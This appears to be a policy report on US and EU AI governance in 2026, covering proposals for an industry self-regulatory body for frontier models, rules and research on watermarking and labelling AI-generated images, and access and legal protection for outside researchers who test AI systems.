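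In June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these measures excessive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

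The SEC has a regulatory mission and plenty of prestige, two of MIT's conditions for an existing agency. But Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and the security-clearance arrangements to test models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor from parts of CAISI and separate it from NIST, which isn't a regulator. He rejects the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission partly because of their political baggage, a concern Huttenlocher and colleagues had raised in general terms.

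The federal plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body.

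OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch. According to Stan, the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers had not been defined.

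| Proposal | Scope | Supervisor | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2023 | AI that existing agencies and audits cannot cover | A new federal agency, or a suitable existing one | Unspecified |
| Thomas, April and July 2026 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | A new agency drawing on CAISI | Compulsory membership, with fines and suspensions |
| Google, June 2026 | National security and public safety risks from frontier models | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Binding rules, starting with audits of each company's own framework |
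| Hassabis, July 2026 | High-risk capabilities of frontier models | Federal government | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment |
| Treasury plan, July 2026 | Safety of the most advanced models | SEC | Unclear |
| Standards Authority, September 2026 | Testing, incident reports and auditors for frontier AI | None | Undefined |

The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA but lacks the government charter and oversight that Huttenlocher relied on. Without a law requiring membership, Meta could stay out.

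The three companies also compete with one another, so an agreement on when to release models could break antitrust law. FINRA's legal status protects it from that problem. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

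The 2026 proposals also differ from MIT's in scope. A frontier model that helps people make biological weapons could come under any of these proposals. A cheap voice-cloning program might fall outside every existing agency's remit and so come under the agency MIT proposes, but none of the later bodies would regulate it because it is not a frontier model. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the related complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

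### Industry capture

A regulator funded by its industry may end up serving it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA still faces the same suspicion. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called its rulebook revision a "path towards securities industry appeasement", and witnesses generally wanted stronger SEC oversight, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The danger may be greater in AI, where an SRO would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker.

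Thomas first answers that industry already shapes AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least bring some of that influence into a public process. Scandals have also led to reforms. After the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, for example, the SEC required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

In Thomas's July design, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors together, whereas in April he had wanted a seat for every company. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so no single developer could put much financial pressure on it. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals examined, which seems plausible unless they all dislike the same rule.

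Two of these protections are weaker than they look. Google both sells computing and builds models, so part of the levy would still come from a member. Thomas would require every independent candidate to win the votes of most industry governors, so that the industry respects whoever is chosen, but this would give the industry a veto over the people who oversee it.

The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that AI companies fund shared testing infrastructure but not the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This deals with the conflict of interest more directly, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards, and Thomas wants to avoid relying on Congress for money every year. The Standards Authority would have none of these protections unless its founders chose to adopt them.

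### Public power in private hands

The Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate government power to private bodies. Courts have let such bodies help with regulation as long as public officials keep the final say. The Cato Institute article describes *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA likely could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would effectively have barred the firm from the securities business. An order blocking an AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a court would probably expect a federal agency to review that too.

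Thomas accepts this. In Thomas's design, the supervisor would approve the SRO's rules, hear appeals and be able to enforce the law itself. But closer supervision makes the SRO slower. In April, Thomas wanted minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, to take effect immediately. In July, Thomas wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules, and that the Constitution prohibits them from taking effect without government approval. If an updated benchmark counts as a new rule, the SRO would lose some of the responsiveness that was Huttenlocher's main reason for wanting one.

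Thomas also makes an argument that is not in the 2023 brief. He writes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will but could not remove the board of a private SRO. This would only partly protect the SRO, because the president would still control its supervisor, which would have to approve the SRO's rules.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority over AI. But he warns that self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and that its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

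### Several bodies instead of one

The Cato Institute article proposes splitting the job among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would develop tests and evaluate models. The agency would either make any decision to punish a company or block a model itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for every evaluator.

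This fits MIT's preference for existing agencies better than a single AI regulator does. It also eases the constitutional problem, because the private bodies would have less power to coerce. But the developer in Thomas's example might need approval from several evaluators for one model, and the article acknowledges that companies could shop around for the most lenient. Some risks also fall outside the field of any existing agency, including loss of control over AI, which the article lists among the dangers of frontier models. Huttenlocher and colleagues would consider a new agency for this kind of gap.

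### Liability protection in return for certification

Compulsory membership needs an act of Congress that may never pass, so some proposals would instead offer companies legal protection for joining voluntarily. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed letting AI developers opt into private governing bodies that the government certifies. In return, they would gain protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. If one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the body, every member could lose the protection. That risk would give companies a reason to choose a strict body and monitor one another.

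Thomas objects that such pressure would be weak in a body with few members, and that the government could respond only after something had gone wrong. He makes a similar complaint about SB-813, a California bill that was pending when he wrote in April 2026. Under the bill, a state commission would license private organizations to verify AI companies, and those organizations could grant liability benefits. Participation would be voluntary, so a company could still compete by spending less on safety.

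Ball's offer is broader than the incentive in the language-model brief because it rewards membership in a certified body rather than the use of particular safety techniques. This matters because the framework relies on the threat of liability to make providers add guardrails and seek audits. If certification covered only biological and cyber risks but protected a developer from every tort claim, a family like the Raines could lose its case over a danger that no evaluator had examined. Limiting protection to the risks evaluators had tested would avoid this, but would also give developers less reason to join.

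## Marking AI-generated content and opening models to outside research

The MIT framework mostly lists requirements the government could place on general-purpose AI, but it is firmer on marking. Huttenlocher and colleagues write that the government should require clear marks on AI-generated images. They want both a label that people can generally see and a mark that machines can detect, such as a watermark.

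Requiring labels on AI-generated content goes beyond the framework's starting rule that AI must meet the same standard as a human doing the same thing. Someone who doctors a photo by hand usually has no duty to disclose it. Huttenlocher and colleagues accept stricter rules where AI has abilities that people lack, and one of their examples is the realistic fake of an actual person or place. They concede that people have long manipulated pictures, but AI makes a convincing fake as easy to produce as a real photo. It also makes disinformation easier to target.

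The one-sentence demand covers images but not video or audio, although the same passage discusses fakes of all three kinds. It doesn't specify whether the company behind the image generator, the person who posts the picture or the platform is responsible for the label. It also makes no exception for harmless pictures, so an AI-generated painting of a dragon would need the same two marks as a fake photo of a senator.

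### How marks work and how they fail

A visible label is a few words on or beside a picture. Many platforms rely on the people who post AI content to declare it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) point out in the companion brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, that the people whose use of AI does the most harm are unlikely to declare it. Cropping the picture can also remove an accurate label.

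Platforms could instead run software that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. It returns only a probability, and it can miss images from a generator it wasn't trained on. Wittenberg and colleagues worry that visible mistakes, such as an AI label on a genuine news photo, would discredit the whole system.

Machine-detectable marks avoid the guesswork because the generator adds them when it creates the picture. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that people can't see but the right software can detect. Because it is part of the picture, it may survive a screenshot. But heavy editing or running the picture through another AI model can destroy it. Someone who runs a downloadable generator on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off. A detector finds only the patterns it was built to recognize, so a negative result doesn't prove that a picture is real.

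The other method is a signed provenance record. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone makes an image, the software attaches information about the tool, the author and later edits, and signs it cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. A camera can do the same, so the standard can also be used to authenticate real photos. But a screenshot does not keep the record, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

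Wittenberg and colleagues favor signed records because they consider them less prone to manipulation and evasion than self-declaration or detection software. They think governments could require companies to adopt a common standard. They are right about manipulation, since signatures are very hard to forge, but too optimistic about evasion, since taking a screenshot of a picture removes its signature. A watermark is harder to remove but usually carries much less information about where a picture came from, so it makes sense to use both.

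### The fake arrest of Donald Trump

In March 2023, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of police arresting Donald Trump in the street. No such arrest had happened. Higgins said in his post that he was making the pictures, but they soon spread without that explanation.

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for labeling such a picture. A process label tells viewers how the picture was made, for example "AI-generated". An impact label warns that it could mislead them. The fake arrest qualifies for both once it circulates as news. If a magazine used it to illustrate an article about AI fakes, the process label would still be accurate but the warning would be wrong. A genuine photo of police arresting a protester, posted with the false claim that the man on the ground is a Trump aide, would deserve a warning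 but not an "AI-generated" label.

The framework asks for a process label, which is applied because AI created the image. Such labels are easier to apply than labels for misleading content. Midjourney, for example, can watermark the pictures it makes so that any platform can identify them. A watermark can't show whether a caption added later is true, so someone has to judge each post, and many Americans distrust fact-checkers. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people may accept a neutral statement about process more readily than a verdict. But most people who want AI labels are worried about deception, which a process label doesn't address directly.

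The wording of labels matters too. Members of the team surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, asking how well nine common labeling terms described twenty types of content. Some of the content was made with AI and some was not, and both groups included misleading examples. Respondents most consistently applied "AI-generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI-manipulated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They linked "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to misleading content, however it was made. The term "artificial" on its own was a poor choice in China, where respondents took it to mean human-made.

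Respondents also said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. A process label may therefore act as a warning even when nobody intends it to. Wittenberg and colleagues also worried that labeling some fake pictures could make unlabeled fakes more believable. Earlier research had found that when fact-checkers flag some false headlines, readers believe the unflagged ones more. In 2023 nobody had tested whether labels on AI images have the same effect.

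### Experiments on labels

Four of the brief's authors and a colleague then ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The images included one of Higgins's Midjourney pictures. Some participants saw the post without a label, and the rest saw one of several labels below the image. Participants then said whether they would share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and rated how much they believed the post's claim.

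Labels of any kind reduced belief, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and 0.2 is a small effect.) In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". In the second, which tested combinations, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post in either experiment. If the fake arrest carried only the label the framework asks for, somewhat fewer people would believe it, but about as many might share it.

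Labels in actual use may well have less effect than they did in the experiments. Some participants admitted they hadn't noticed the label at first, even with only one post to look at. Every image in the experiments was misleading, so the results can't show how labels affect honest posts.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues filled that gap with 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU. Their posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But people who saw labels in their feed were less likely to accept true claims that came with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with real photos, like the one about the Trump aide. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label as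 a shortcut for judging the claim, although it only indicates how the image was made.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger preprint, reports similar findings from two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them when the claims were true. When only some of the AI images were labeled, unlabeled content seemed more authentic.

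Labeling some AI images could make unlabeled ones seem more authentic, and the size of this effect matters because no system will label everything. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, measured it with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw six AI images and six real photos, and in two of the three groups half of the AI images were labeled. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by 0.057. Most of that gain seems to have gone to real photos, where it does no harm. The rise for unlabeled AI images alone was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real rise. On this evidence, the 2023 worry about unlabeled content was reasonable, but two other harms are better documented: labels cast doubt on true posts and help false claims attached to genuine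 photos.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some of their 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

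This is consistent with the image experiments. A photo of an arrest is evidence that the arrest took place, and learning that AI generated it removes that evidence. But the strength of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so there was no falsehood for a label to expose. Their result is a decent reason to limit the framework's marking requirement to images, though video and audio also work as evidence and would need to be included.

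### Marking laws in California and the European Union

Congress did not pass the two labeling bills introduced in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, as Stanford HAI notes in *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). The existing rules come from California and the EU, where marking requirements took effect together in early August 2026, according to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026).

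California's AI Transparency Act originally required large AI providers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000, which took effect when it was enacted on September 30, amended the law to drop the visible option and keep the hidden mark, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment also ends the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users. The mark must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks a picture for their own marks.

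California therefore requires AI providers to apply only the hidden mark, one of the two in the framework. Dropping the visible label probably made little difference, because a user who wanted to deceive people would never have chosen it. But someone who comes across the picture of the fake arrest now has to suspect that it is AI-generated, find a checking tool and upload it. If they don't know it came from Midjourney, they may have to try several companies' tools. The Act also has rules for large online platforms, and hidden marks will help ordinary viewers much more if platforms read them and display the result.

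Downloadable models remain a weak point. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The provider doesn't have to look for such changes, and enforcement against an anonymous user who removes the marking step is unlikely.

The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of mark. Providers must make certain AI content detectable by machines, while deployers, who put the systems to use, must disclose deepfakes and some kinds of text, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act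 Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

The requirement for visible labels has a large gap, because the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A political party that posted the fake arrest would have to label it, but a private person who posted it as a joke would not. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a friend who receives a picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can read.

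Unlike California, the EU also requires machine-readable marks in text. In 2023, Kim and colleagues listed hard-to-remove text watermarks among the innovations that did not yet exist or were too fragile to deploy. A common method slightly favors certain words wherever several would fit, so that software with the right key can detect the pattern in a long enough passage. Rewording weakens the pattern, but Kim and colleagues wanted a mark that would survive rewriting by another model. By August 2026, Anthropic had described how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

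### Public money for research

Kim and colleagues thought that text watermarks, better guardrails, models that outsiders can easily inspect, and "guaranteed forgetting" received too little investment compared with work on making models more capable. Guaranteed forgetting would remove a dangerous or private piece of information from a model so thoroughly that no prompt could recover it. Kim and colleagues wanted regulation and public money to make up the shortfall.

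In the main brief, Huttenlocher and colleagues ask more broadly for regulation and liability law to encourage research on making AI beneficial, much as car regulation pushed carmakers and universities to work on safer and cleaner vehicles. They also want the government to spend more on public research, especially on large-scale systems such as language models, because so many other products depend on them. They do not propose giving researchers a right to examine a company's model.

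The closest federal program to what they describe is the National AI Research Resource, which is meant to give researchers computing power, data and models they couldn't otherwise afford. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later with other agencies and contributions from companies, and in 2025 it invited proposals to run a permanent operations center. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in Congress in July 2023, proposed to establish the resource in law.

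Such a resource fits the framework's recommendation fairly well, since a university with enough computing power can train a model or study the inner workings of a downloadable one. It doesn't open up the commercial systems most people use. OpenAI pledged credits for its models to the pilot, but credits let researchers query a model without examining its internals, and a company can stop donating access.

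### Access and protection for outside testers

Suppose a university researcher suspects that the résumé-screening tool from the hiring example marks down older applicants. A grant would pay for her time but wouldn't give her access to the tool, which the vendor sells only to employers. She could pay to use the general-purpose model it runs on and send that model a thousand résumés with altered graduation years, but she wouldn't know how the vendor instructs the model or turns its answers into scores.

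Kim and colleagues would require providers of specialized tools to support external audits and red teaming if they host the model or keep it in-house. They don't say who would qualify as an external auditor, so a provider might satisfy the rule by hiring a firm it likes. For a hosted general-purpose model, they list only "auditing", which they explain as the developer auditing how people use the system. These priorities are odd, because a flaw in a general-purpose model can affect many products.

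The proposal to store old copies of models used in regulated fields would preserve the evidence an outside researcher needs, but its stated purpose is to support investigations. An agency looking into a complaint could presumably demand a copy, but an academic could not. Anyone can examine downloadable models without asking, which Kim and colleagues count among the advantages of such models.

They also want incentives for "white-hat" users to find a system's flaws before malicious users do, so that the flaws can be fixed. Computer security has worked this way for years, and many software companies pay outsiders who report holes. But rewards are of limited use if looking for flaws can get someone banned or sued. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon looks much like a person who wants to build one, and terms of service often forbid what both are doing.

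In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and responsibly report what they find, and not to close those people's accounts. The protection against account closures may matter more in practice. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt research on bias and other flaws in AI from the ban on circumventing digital locks, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control over accounts and not from that ban.

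Europe has gone further, though only voluntarily. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models for research. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow rules such as leaving other users' data alone. The commitment covers only risks on the scale of biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so it would be little use to the researcher with the résumés. Companies also choose which applicants get access, and Meta refused to sign the code.

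California took another route in 2026, passing laws that set what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Such standards could make a hired auditor's report more trustworthy, but the researcher would still need permission to test the tool from the vendor or from an employer that had bought it.
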